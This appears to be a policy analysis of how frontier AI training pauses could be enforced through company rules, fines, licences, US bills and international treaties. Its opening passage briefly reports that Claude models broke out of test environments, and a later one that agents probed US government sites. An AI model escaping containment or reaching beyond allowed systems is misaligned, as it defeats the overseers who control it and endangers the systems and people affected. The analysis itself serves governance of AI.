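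After Claude models broke out of test environments, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused nonessential training, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). So a rule that relies on goodwill may get a company to stop after its own incident, but it can't be counted on to get other companies to stop too.

The evidence on staff pressure is weaker. Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a company meeting in September, after several resignations and public warnings from former researchers. This pressure may have pushed OpenAI towards talks with its rivals. But the first pause came earlier and the second had a separate trigger, so neither shows that fear of losing staff can stop a training run. No public evidence shows whether the pauses helped OpenAI recruit.

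Fear of federal regulation probably had little influence. Around the time the second pause began, Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI was also asking for stricter rules at the time. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on Congress to make national safety requirements mandatory. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its executives met Trump, so it may have wanted to look responsible. That could explain the timing of the announcement, but not why the model fell short.

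OpenAI paused both times to fix specific security faults, and it could resume once it had tested the fixes. A pause meant to last until researchers learn how to control much stronger models has no such obvious end. OpenAI also kept its customers throughout, and the pauses lasted two weeks or less, which gave rivals, investors and employees little time to react. We can therefore learn very little from them about whether a company would stay paused for a year while a competitor released better models.

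OpenAI also chose the scope of each pause and decided when to resume. It can now cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. But a company that judges its own documents can approve them because a rival is catching up.

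A designer could ask each company to publish its own rule for stopping. For example, if an agent escaped from a sealed environment, the company would halt training of that model and similar ones for at least 14 days, and let its embedded evaluators publish their view before training resumed. Each company would have to write its rule independently to keep the antitrust risk low. The request is realistic because OpenAI has already paused for this long on its own. A pause of six months or more would need rewards and penalties that companies cannot safely arrange among themselves.

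## Setting rewards and penalties for companies in law

A law can make a company pause against its will only if the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance that inspectors catch the company, exceeds the gain from cheating. If a company could gain $5 billion by secretly restarting its research, and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $10 billion.

This assumes that the company keeps its gain even when inspectors catch it. The penalty can be lower if the regulator can also take the gain away.

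| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the company keeps its gain | Penalty needed if it loses the gain too |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $5.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% | $50 billion | $45 billion |

Taking away a company's gain from breaking the pause helps a lot when detection is good but very little when it is poor. It is also hard to take away the whole gain. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the face-recognition models it had developed from users' photos. A regulator could order a company to delete a model trained during a pause, but the researchers would still know how they built it.

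A company may also care more about its lead than about money. In the first race model, racing alone raised the leader's chance of winning from 60% to 80%. If winning were worth $1 trillion, the extra 20 percentage points would be worth $200 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $400 billion to deter racing, which is more than any regulator could collect.

A penalty measured in time might work better. For every day that a company cheated, it would have to stay paused for several days after its rivals resumed. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must be more than two days for each day of cheating to deter it. The regulator then doesn't have to estimate what a day's lead is worth in dollars.

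### What current laws can fine

California's and New York's maximum fines are tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. Ayobami's *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the European figure below, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the figures for the FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US House. The last column uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $184 million a day.

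| Law or bill | Maximum fine | How long Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 8 or 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, for developers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue | 11 days |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1 million per violation per day | 8 minutes for each day |
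| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 78 minutes for each day |

Small fines may be enough to enforce the low-cost duties in the two state laws, but they would not enforce a pause. The maximum European fine, about $2 billion for Anthropic, would not deter a company that stood to gain $5 billion from a violation, even if it were certain to be caught.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied an emergency order for 90 days would owe up to $900 million per violation. Anthropic earns that much in about five days. Prosecutors might count several violations, and they could also bring criminal charges against willful offenders. Executives may fear those charges more than a fine that shareholders pay.

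### Losing chips, licenses or contracts

Suspending a company's license to sell its models would cost it far more than these fines. Ninety days without sales would cost Anthropic about $17 billion at its third-quarter rate. If violations had a 50% chance of being detected, the expected loss would be $8.5 billion, more than a $5 billion gain from breaking the rules. But hospitals, banks and government offices would also lose access to Claude, so officials might hesitate to suspend the license, and Anthropic would know that.

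A regulator could penalize a company by taking away only the chips it uses for research, which would avoid disrupting service to customers. This penalty would also work on a company without a product, which would owe nothing under a fine based on revenue. The regulator could order cloud suppliers to cut off OpenAI or Anthropic, but Google runs its own data centers, so the regulator would need inspectors inside them.

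Losing public contracts would deter only companies that sell a lot to the government. Anthropic already faced that threat in February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

### Escalating penalties, and breaches that can't wait

Regulators seldom start with their harshest penalty. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe enforcement as a pyramid. An agency begins with persuasion and a warning. If a company keeps breaking a rule, the agency moves up to a fine, then to suspension and finally to exclusion from the industry. It moves back down when the company cooperates.

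Ayres and Braithwaite expect most cases to end near the bottom of the pyramid because companies know the penalties at the top are severe. An agency that could only close companies down would rarely dare to do it, so companies could ignore it. Starting with mild measures also makes it easier for a company to admit a mistake. If a company could lose its license over a first late incident report, its staff would have a strong reason not to report incidents at all.

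Ayobami applies a similar scale to AI. A company that filed a safety report late would pay a fine, which would grow with each repeat offense. A company that released a model without the required outside testing could have to halt training. One that defied an order to pause or falsified its test results could lose its license and face prosecution.

The pyramid fails if the company can do irreversible harm before the agency reaches the stronger penalties. Suppose a company restarts forbidden training. The agency gives it 14 days to answer a warning, takes 60 days to impose a fine and needs 30 more to order a suspension, so the suspension comes after 104 days. If results on Anthropic's code-speedup test kept growing as fast as they did in the year to April 2026, they would more than double in that time. By then, the company might have used its new model to design the next one, or someone might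 have stolen a copy of the new model.

A pause law should therefore match the agency's first response to the harm that a breach could cause. A company that filed paperwork late would first get a warning. If it restarted restricted training, hid a model or blocked an inspector, the agency would order an immediate halt and investigate afterwards. A House bill introduced in July works somewhat like this. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, regulators could slow a model, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on how severe the threat is.

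A mistaken 14-day halt could waste up to $1.6 billion at OpenAI, which spends roughly $113 million a day on research if research makes up half of its costs. The halt would be worth that cost if it had more than about a 0.5% chance of preventing a $300 billion disaster, such as the attack by AI agents that Amodei fears. The law could entitle the company to repayment if the agency turned out to be wrong, which would also make the agency more careful.

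Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed outside assessor that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, without advance notice if the danger was too close to allow it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

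However, the secretary would have to show imminent danger, so a company that broke a pause early on, with a model that was not yet dangerous, might escape the order. A pause law should make the breach itself sufficient grounds for an order.

### Rewards, and how companies could exploit them

Penalties give a company no reason to want a pause, and a company that expects only penalties will lobby against the law. Congress could offer seven kinds of reward. The entries for these rewards are judgments.

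| Reward | Whom it would move most | Cost to the public | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from existing models | Companies with many customers | Existing risks stay in use | Disguise research as customer service |
| Public contracts | Companies that sell to government | Higher prices and dependence on a few suppliers | Win the contract through a compliant subsidiary |
| Compute for safety research | Safety researchers and companies short of chips | The price of the chips | Use it to improve models |
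| Compensation | Followers and investors | Possibly tens of billions of dollars | Inflate research plans before the talks |
| Faster approval for strong safety evidence | Companies with a new model ready | Less time to find faults | Choose tests the model will pass |
| Limits on liability | Companies and investors with a lot to lose | Less care, and victims who cannot recover their losses | Do the minimum that earns protection |
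| One federal law instead of state laws | Companies that operate nationwide | States can't fix gaps | Lobby for a weak federal rule |

Customer revenue costs the government the least of these rewards because customers pay it. But it does little for a company with few customers, which needs another reward.

Public contracts would work as an incentive only if companies trusted the government to honor them. After February, Anthropic might doubt that good conduct in a pause would protect its contracts. A government that relies on one company's models may also hesitate to suspend them.

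A company could easily use subsidized chips to improve its own models. The AI Futures Project would let companies meet a minimum for safety research by donating compute to outside nonprofits. Donating the compute makes it harder for a company to use it on its own models, but it is a weaker reward because the donor gains less.

Compensation should cover costs that an auditor can find in contracts signed before the talks, not profits the company says it would have made. At $113 million a day, OpenAI's research would cost about $21 billion over six months. If OpenAI could use three-quarters of its research chips to serve customers and the government paid for the rest, the government would pay about $5 billion. Voters might reasonably object to paying a company to stop doing something dangerous.

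Faster approval works as a reward only under pacing or as a promise for when a pause ends, because a full pause leaves no new frontier models to approve. A regulator could review a model in 30 days instead of 90 if the company had let outsiders choose the tests. If companies chose their own tests, they could get the faster review by picking easy ones.

### Taxes, permits and deposits

Congress could also put a price on research instead of banning it. The AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies as options but doesn't develop them.

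Suppose companies A and B each have 10 units of research compute. A unit is worth $3 billion a year to A and $1 billion to B. Under a flat ban, both stop. The government could instead tax each unit at $2 billion. It could also give each company five permits, each allowing one unit of research, and let the companies trade them. In this example, permits trade at $2 billion each.

| Rule | A's research | B's research | A's loss | B's loss |
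|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | 0 | 0 | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Cap of 5 units each | 5 | 5 | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| Tax of $2 billion a unit | 10 | 0 | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 tradable permits each | 10 | 0 | $10 billion | $0 |
| The same permits, but no company may use more than 6 | 6 | 4 | $14 billion | $4 billion |

Both companies prefer tradable permits to the simple cap. B sells all five of its permits to A and loses nothing, so the leader compensates the follower without public money. But A can then return to full speed, so the permits halve total research without slowing the leader. This defeats the purpose if the main danger comes from the fastest developer. Limiting how many permits one company may use fixes most of this problem, but also removes most of the gains from trade.

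A tax has the same problem, and it also requires the government to guess what research is worth to each company. A tax of $0.9 billion a unit would stop neither company, while $3.1 billion would stop both. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a fixed limit is better than a price when harm rises steeply with each extra unit. A small step past a dangerous capability might do enormous harm, so his argument favors limits here. The tax does raise $20 billion, which could pay for inspectors or compensate B.

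A forfeitable deposit is a way to enforce a ban rather than an alternative to one. Each company would pay a sum into an independent account before the pause and get it back in stages if it complied. In the opening example, the deposit would have to exceed $10 billion. The regulator would already hold the money, so a company could not avoid the penalty by going bankrupt.

A $10 billion deposit would cost a company $500 million a year at a 5% cost of capital. That might be a nuisance for Google, but OpenAI would have to deposit nearly all of the $11 billion from the first part of its new funding round. Smaller deposits could be enough if inspectors caught cheats more reliably.

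### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask Congress for

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block releases, internal use and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk.
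3. Embedded evaluators would get access much like that of employees.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, for example through the 60-to-90-day wait.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wants to make these rules compulsory because one company that refuses can endanger everyone, however careful the others are. His proposal consists almost entirely of duties. In return, a company gets assurance that its rivals must obey the same rules, but no money or legal protection. That may be enough for Anthropic, which already wants to slow down, but it offers little to Meta.

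A government that could block internal training runs under Amodei's second principle would have most of the legal power it needs for a pause. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and thinks companies can build it safely.

His critics doubt that the package is strong enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", so persuading other companies to copy them while racing ahead is a poor bargain. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs quoted by Stanton, stresses the need for AI experts who do not work for AI companies.

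In June, OpenAI offered Congress a more explicit trade in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The blueprint would make outside audits, incident reports, risk evaluations and security for model weights national requirements. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety, replacing them with federal law. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought this could be the minimum workable deal if the details were good.

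According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the blueprint would let the federal AI center, CAISI, evaluate models but not block them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint's main requirements depend on steps it leaves out. For example, the government can't reserve its contracts for companies that pass an audit until competent auditors exist.

OpenAI went further in September, when it called for mandatory evaluations of models before release, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. It also endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would let the government suspend a company's work.

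Lehane promised that OpenAI would keep supporting state bills until Congress acted. The company had already asked California to add rules to SB 53, but an expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing harm might be only part of its motive. A stricter law can also keep out smaller rivals.

### Bills pending in December 2026

| Bill | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Let the commerce secretary suspend work on a dangerous model | Sent to House committees in July |
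| Kill-switch bill | Let regulators slow, restrict, suspend or shut down a model | Introduced in the House in July |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's proposal | Require care to prevent catastrophes; let the government block releases | No published text by mid-September |
| SAFE AI Act | Let an agency require limits on capability growth or on inputs | Draft |
| Banks-Schiff bill | Let rivals share information about threats despite antitrust law | Introduced in the Senate in July |

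None of these bills would pause the whole industry. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) may have the best chance of becoming law, since LegiScan lists three sponsors from each party. But to stop five leading developers for about six months under the act, the commerce secretary would need to issue two 90-day orders against each company, with a separate finding of imminent danger for each of the ten orders.

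The bill also has a weak test for ordinary safety work. Assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company could justify a riskier model by promising greater benefits.

The Senate proposal would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), senators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests and how much power the government would get. A power to block releases would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

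The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress and have promised to make AI a priority, but Trump can veto what they pass.

### Limits on liability

Tort law lets people sue a company that harms them by failing to take reasonable care. Companies and their investors would value a law that capped the damages or protected any company that followed the safety rules. For Anthropic, a cap would remove the risk of damages above that limit, which insurers might not cover.

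A cap on damages would also remove a reason to be careful. Suppose a security measure costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. With full liability, the company expects to save $500 million in damages, so the measure pays for itself. If the law caps damages at $20 billion, the company expects to save only $100 million and won't buy it. A law that used a cap to win a company's support for a pause could therefore make the company's existing models more dangerous.

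In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that complying with AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also disagrees with the view, which Sacks seems to hold, that liability alone is enough. OpenAI's blueprint rules out "blanket safe harbors", though that wording leaves room for narrower ones.

Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability and add regulation. That is sensible, because damages can't deter a company from causing a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

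Congress could protect companies more safely by barring lawsuits over the pause itself, such as those by customers whose promised model arrives late, shareholders whose shares fall, or consumers who claim that a joint slowdown breaks antitrust law. This would remove a real reason for companies to refuse to pause, and people harmed by AI could still sue.

### One federal law instead of many

Replacing state laws with a federal law, known as preemption, would spare companies from following several sets of rules and could help win Republican support. Before the midterm elections, the Institute for Law & AI thought Republicans would need a deal that won over seven Democratic senators to pass a ban on state AI laws. From January, Democrats will need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster and Trump's signature to avoid a veto. Preemption is one of the few things they can offer in return.

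The public would lose less from this trade if the federal law were much stronger than the state laws it replaced. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice had passed. California can fine a company $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could help enforce it.

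But if the federal law turned out to be too weak, states would no longer have the power to pass stricter laws. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that states even have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

How much states would give up depends on the wording. Roll Call (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act, an early version of the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not their use. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed parts of that draft.

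The July bill is narrower. It would stop states from adding rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. New York probably could not add the audits proposed in its second RAISE Act, but it might still be able to limit companies' computing resources, since the summary does not list such limits among the rules the bill would block.

The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials 180 days to write the main rules, and they might miss the deadline. If federal preemption of state rules started on the day the bill passed, states could not apply their own rules in the meantime. It would be better for preemption to start only once the federal rules were in force, and to end if the government stopped enforcing them or let the pause lapse early. Companies that wanted to keep a single national rulebook would then have a reason to defend the pause.

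## Giving governments reasons to join

A US law that paused Anthropic and OpenAI would not stop DeepSeek, and American officials treat this as a reason not to slow down at all. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, he objected only to pausing alone, so a joint pause would meet his objection if both governments expected to gain from it and could check on each other.

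### What each government would want in return

The United States is ahead, so it would want to keep its lead and see proof that China had stopped. It would also resist a world regulator. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump spoke against global rules for AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A deal between two governments, each with a veto, would suit him better.

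China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and the result to be "fair and equitable", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Because China is behind in frontier AI, it would also want access to better chips and some assurance that a pause wouldn't lock it into second place.

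*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Beijing courts other countries with open-source AI. A pause that stopped developers from publishing the weights of strong models would also deprive China of this tool.

Most other countries have no frontier developer, but some could determine whether a pause succeeds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that few companies make AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the market for AI chip memory.

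Countries that host data centers also matter because they could shelter a developer that wanted to escape the pause. One site with a hundred thousand H100 chips is enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

The entries in this table are judgments.

| Government | What it would give up | What it would want |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The chance to extend its lead | Proof that China has stopped; a veto over the rules |
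| China | The chance to catch up | Chips; equal standing; a limit on the US |
| Chip suppliers, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands | Sales for research | Other orders; protection from retaliation |
| Data center hosts | Freedom to choose tenants | Steady work for their sites |
| Countries that only use AI | Better models later | Cheap access to existing models; a say in the rules |

### How the Montreal Protocol brought in reluctant countries

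The Montreal Protocol is the best-known treaty that gave countries different terms and still got all of them to join. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The most important were CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the treaty, promising to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1998.

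Developing countries used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators. The treaty gave them an extra ten years to comply, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. Governments later tightened the limits for both groups and replaced the halving with a complete phase-out.

| Limit on CFC use | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
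|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989 | 1999 |
| Large cuts | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005, 85% by 2007 |
| End, with small exemptions | 1996 | 2010 |

The extra time did not win over China or India, which wanted help with the cost of switching. In 1990 the members created a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to cover the additional cost of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. They set its budget at $160 million for the first three years and agreed to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

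Industrial and developing countries each hold seven of the 14 seats on the committee that runs the fund. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs a majority of both groups, so the donors can't impose terms on their own. The fund has received more than $4 billion since it began, and for 2024 to 2026 the members gave it a record $965 million.

The treaty also used trade bans to penalize countries that stayed out. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from nonmembers, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also stopped importing nonmembers' refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. A nonmember could avoid these bans by showing that it obeyed the treaty's limits. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992.

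By 2009 every UN member state had joined the Montreal Protocol. Members have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-destroying chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Stricter treaties usually attract fewer members, but this one gained members as its limits tightened.

### Why ozone was easier than AI

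DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them and could sell substitutes. A company that makes frontier models has no substitute to sell in their place.

The United States also had a reason to act alone. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run. It put the benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at about $1.4 trillion if no other country took part and $3.6 trillion if others did. The United States therefore faced no prisoner's dilemma, because it gained from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. Few people in Washington believe the country would gain from pausing frontier AI development regardless of what others do.

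The military stakes were small too. Armed forces used related chemicals to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, but they could keep recycled stocks. Nobody expected a country to gain a decisive advantage in war by being the last to give up CFCs.

The Montreal Protocol's later deadlines for developing countries are the hardest part to copy in an AI agreement. During its grace period, China became the world's largest producer of CFCs. This temporarily harmed the ozone layer but threatened nobody's security, and the treaty still ended the production on schedule. If China could continue frontier AI research for ten years after the United States stopped, it would take the lead, so the United States would not sign.

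Countries far from the frontier could safely have longer deadlines, for instance to register their chips or set up an inspectorate. A fund would also suit them. At $2 an hour, renting 100,000 H100 chips to run existing models for poorer countries would cost about $1.75 billion a year, more than five times the ozone fund's current annual budget. But by Epoch AI's estimates, that is only about 12% of the number of chips OpenAI alone was using for research at the end of 2025. A pause would free up those research chips, so they could be a cheap way to reward other countries for joining.

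Trade bans could be even stronger for AI than for CFCs, because so few companies supply the chips. But they'd work much better if China joined, since it already makes some AI chips of its own and could sell them to other countries that refused to join. A designer should therefore settle terms with Beijing before threatening anyone else.

### The nuclear bargain and its broken promises

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, involves military stakes closer to those of AI. It let countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections.

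In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many members also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and that protection probably mattered more to West Germany or Japan than either promise.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, and 191 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. The nuclear powers still have about 12,000 warheads, so members without weapons have good reason to feel cheated.

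The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time to meet the same obligations as everyone else. The inequality under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no end date, which has caused resentment. A pause that let the United States keep the strongest models forever while barring other countries from building their own would cause the same resentment.

Sharing a technology can also help the recipient break the rules. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI chips pose the same problem, since a country that receives them to run models for customers can also use them to train a new model.

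A pause would need a better record than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which has had four exceptions in fifty years. Scher and colleagues credit the treaty with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they argue that a single country building superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear war. On that view, a pause could not allow any exceptions.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

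Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely. In November 2025 they published the text of a treaty that would do this. The treaty could last for decades, so it is closer to an open-ended ban than to the six-month pause of the 2023 letter.

The United States and China would start as the only members of an executive council, which would act by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and could change the limits, but either country could veto its decisions. Other countries could join the treaty, and they could also join the council if it agreed. Each member would have to enforce the rules on its own companies.

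The dollar figures below use the rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip.

| Training | Rule | Approximate cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight | Under $14,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Over 10^24 operations | Banned | Over $1.4 million |
| Over 10^23 operations on a model that already exists | Banned | Over $140,000 |

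The technical body could make exceptions, such as for medical AI or self-driving cars, but the limits are still extremely strict. The ban begins at a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier developer. It would restrict startups and universities that a pause on frontier companies could safely exempt. A French company that wanted to spend $100,000 on training would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

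Members would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them into sites open to inspectors. Companies could still own the chips and run existing models on them.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because these methods would let developers reach dangerous capabilities with runs below the limits. The same restrictions would cover work on training models across scattered sites and on designing or manufacturing better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing diseases, could continue. The restrictions would directly affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people, and officials could interview them and keep track of where they work.

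Members could keep their AI chips and buy more, with purchases approved by default. Non-members would get no AI chips or chip-making machines, and members could also cut off their access to rented chips and AI models. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger action to disrupt the project. The main reward for joining is therefore permission to keep using things that many countries already have, which a government that resents the threat may consider a poor offer.

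The researchers don't expect any government to accept all this now. They propose to start with measures that build trust and openness, then add restrictions in stages. They also consider registering sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following thirty. This would make it easier for inspectors to keep up, but it would also give a cheating government longer to hide its smaller sites.

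Their text is out of date in one important way. It concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. The researchers warned that if a model could automate this research, a treaty would also have to control how people used the model, which would require much more intrusive inspections. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so a government adopting the treaty would probably have to add limits on using AI for AI research.

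### Amodei's ladder

Agreements with authoritarian governments are the third step of Amodei's plan, though he writes that the steps don't have to be taken strictly in order. ABC News lists three levels of agreement he describes, from easiest to hardest. The assessments in the last two columns are judgments.

| Agreement | What each country would give up | Effect on the speed of AI development |
|---|---|---|
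| Ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Almost nothing | None |
| Test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body | Some secrecy and time | Small |
| Set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves | Part of its fastest research | Possibly large |

The first two levels would let the governments practice working together while giving up little, though neither would be a pause. Amodei compares the third, a speed limit, to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison works if the United States and China both fear that much stronger AI could undermine their nuclear deterrents. China would then gain from a limit because it would also restrain the United States.

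But Amodei also tells American readers that pacing doesn't require giving up their country's lead. That makes it easier to persuade the US government to accept pacing, but it gives the Chinese government a reason to refuse.

He also supports export controls. In June he listed limits on chip exports among the policies that have "common-sense appeal" to politicians with different views, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy work, told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

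### Using export controls as a bargaining chip

If Chhabra is right, chips are also the most valuable thing the United States could offer China. In July 2025 Bessent said that restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip had been a "negotiating chip" in trade talks. In talks about a pause, Washington could offer to relax its chip controls in exchange for research limits that inspectors could check.

Supporters of the controls reply, with good reason, that the United States can't take a chip back after selling it. Suppose China has 10 units of computing power and receives another 20 for serving customers. If it then left the agreement, it could restart its research with three times as much computing power as before.

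The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the controls on chip sales to China, linking them to a belief that whoever first builds AI resembling AGI will gain a lasting strategic advantage. Someone who rejects that belief would see less reason to keep China behind, and less danger in selling it chips as part of a deal.

How the United States supplied the chips would matter a great deal. These entries are judgments too.

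| Offer | Value to China | What China keeps if it breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips in data centers in other countries | Moderate | Nothing once the host cuts it off |
| Selling chips in small batches to inspected sites | High | The batches it has received |
| Selling all the chips at the start | High | All the chips |
| Selling machines that make chips | Very high | The ability to make chips for years |

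Renting looks like the best place to start. It would also bring business to countries that host data centers, although China might not want to depend on sites that an American ally could switch off. Selling in batches could follow once both sides had kept the agreement for about a year.

The draft treaty makes a similar distinction. Members could usually buy chips from each other, but sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of the whole executive council. The United States could therefore keep blocking sales of those machines to China even after China joined.

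### Would China accept a pause that kept it behind?

Whether a pause would hurt China depends on what would happen without one. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind, and a two-year pause would keep the gap at eight months. If the gap would otherwise grow by four months a year, the pause prevents them from falling 16 months behind. If it would otherwise shrink by four months a year, the pause prevents them from catching up.

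Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which suggests that the gap could grow. But China's Kimi K3 beat American frontier models on several benchmarks in July 2026, and a government is likely to trust its own leading companies more than foreign estimates of compute. Tight export controls should make a pause more attractive to China by making the race harder to win. But they also convince Beijing that Washington wants to keep it behind permanently, and encourage it to build a chip industry that the United States can't cut off.

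There is precedent for a country that is behind agreeing to stay behind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of large warships each, and Japan only 315,000. Japan had asked for a higher share, but it could not afford to outbuild the United States, which also promised not to fortify the Philippines and Guam further. American codebreakers had read Japan's instructions to its negotiators and knew the lowest share it would accept. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, after a more nationalist Japanese government withdrew from the treaty.

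Pacing would allow better terms than that. Because China has much less compute than the United States, a lighter limit for China would barely reduce the total effect. In this example, the United States has 90 units of research compute and China has 10, and the United States cuts its research by 80%.

| China's cut | Units the US keeps | Units China keeps | US advantage | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
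| 80% | 18 | 2 | 9 to 1 | 80 |
| 50% | 18 | 5 | 3.6 to 1 | 77 |
| 20% | 18 | 8 | 2.25 to 1 | 74 |

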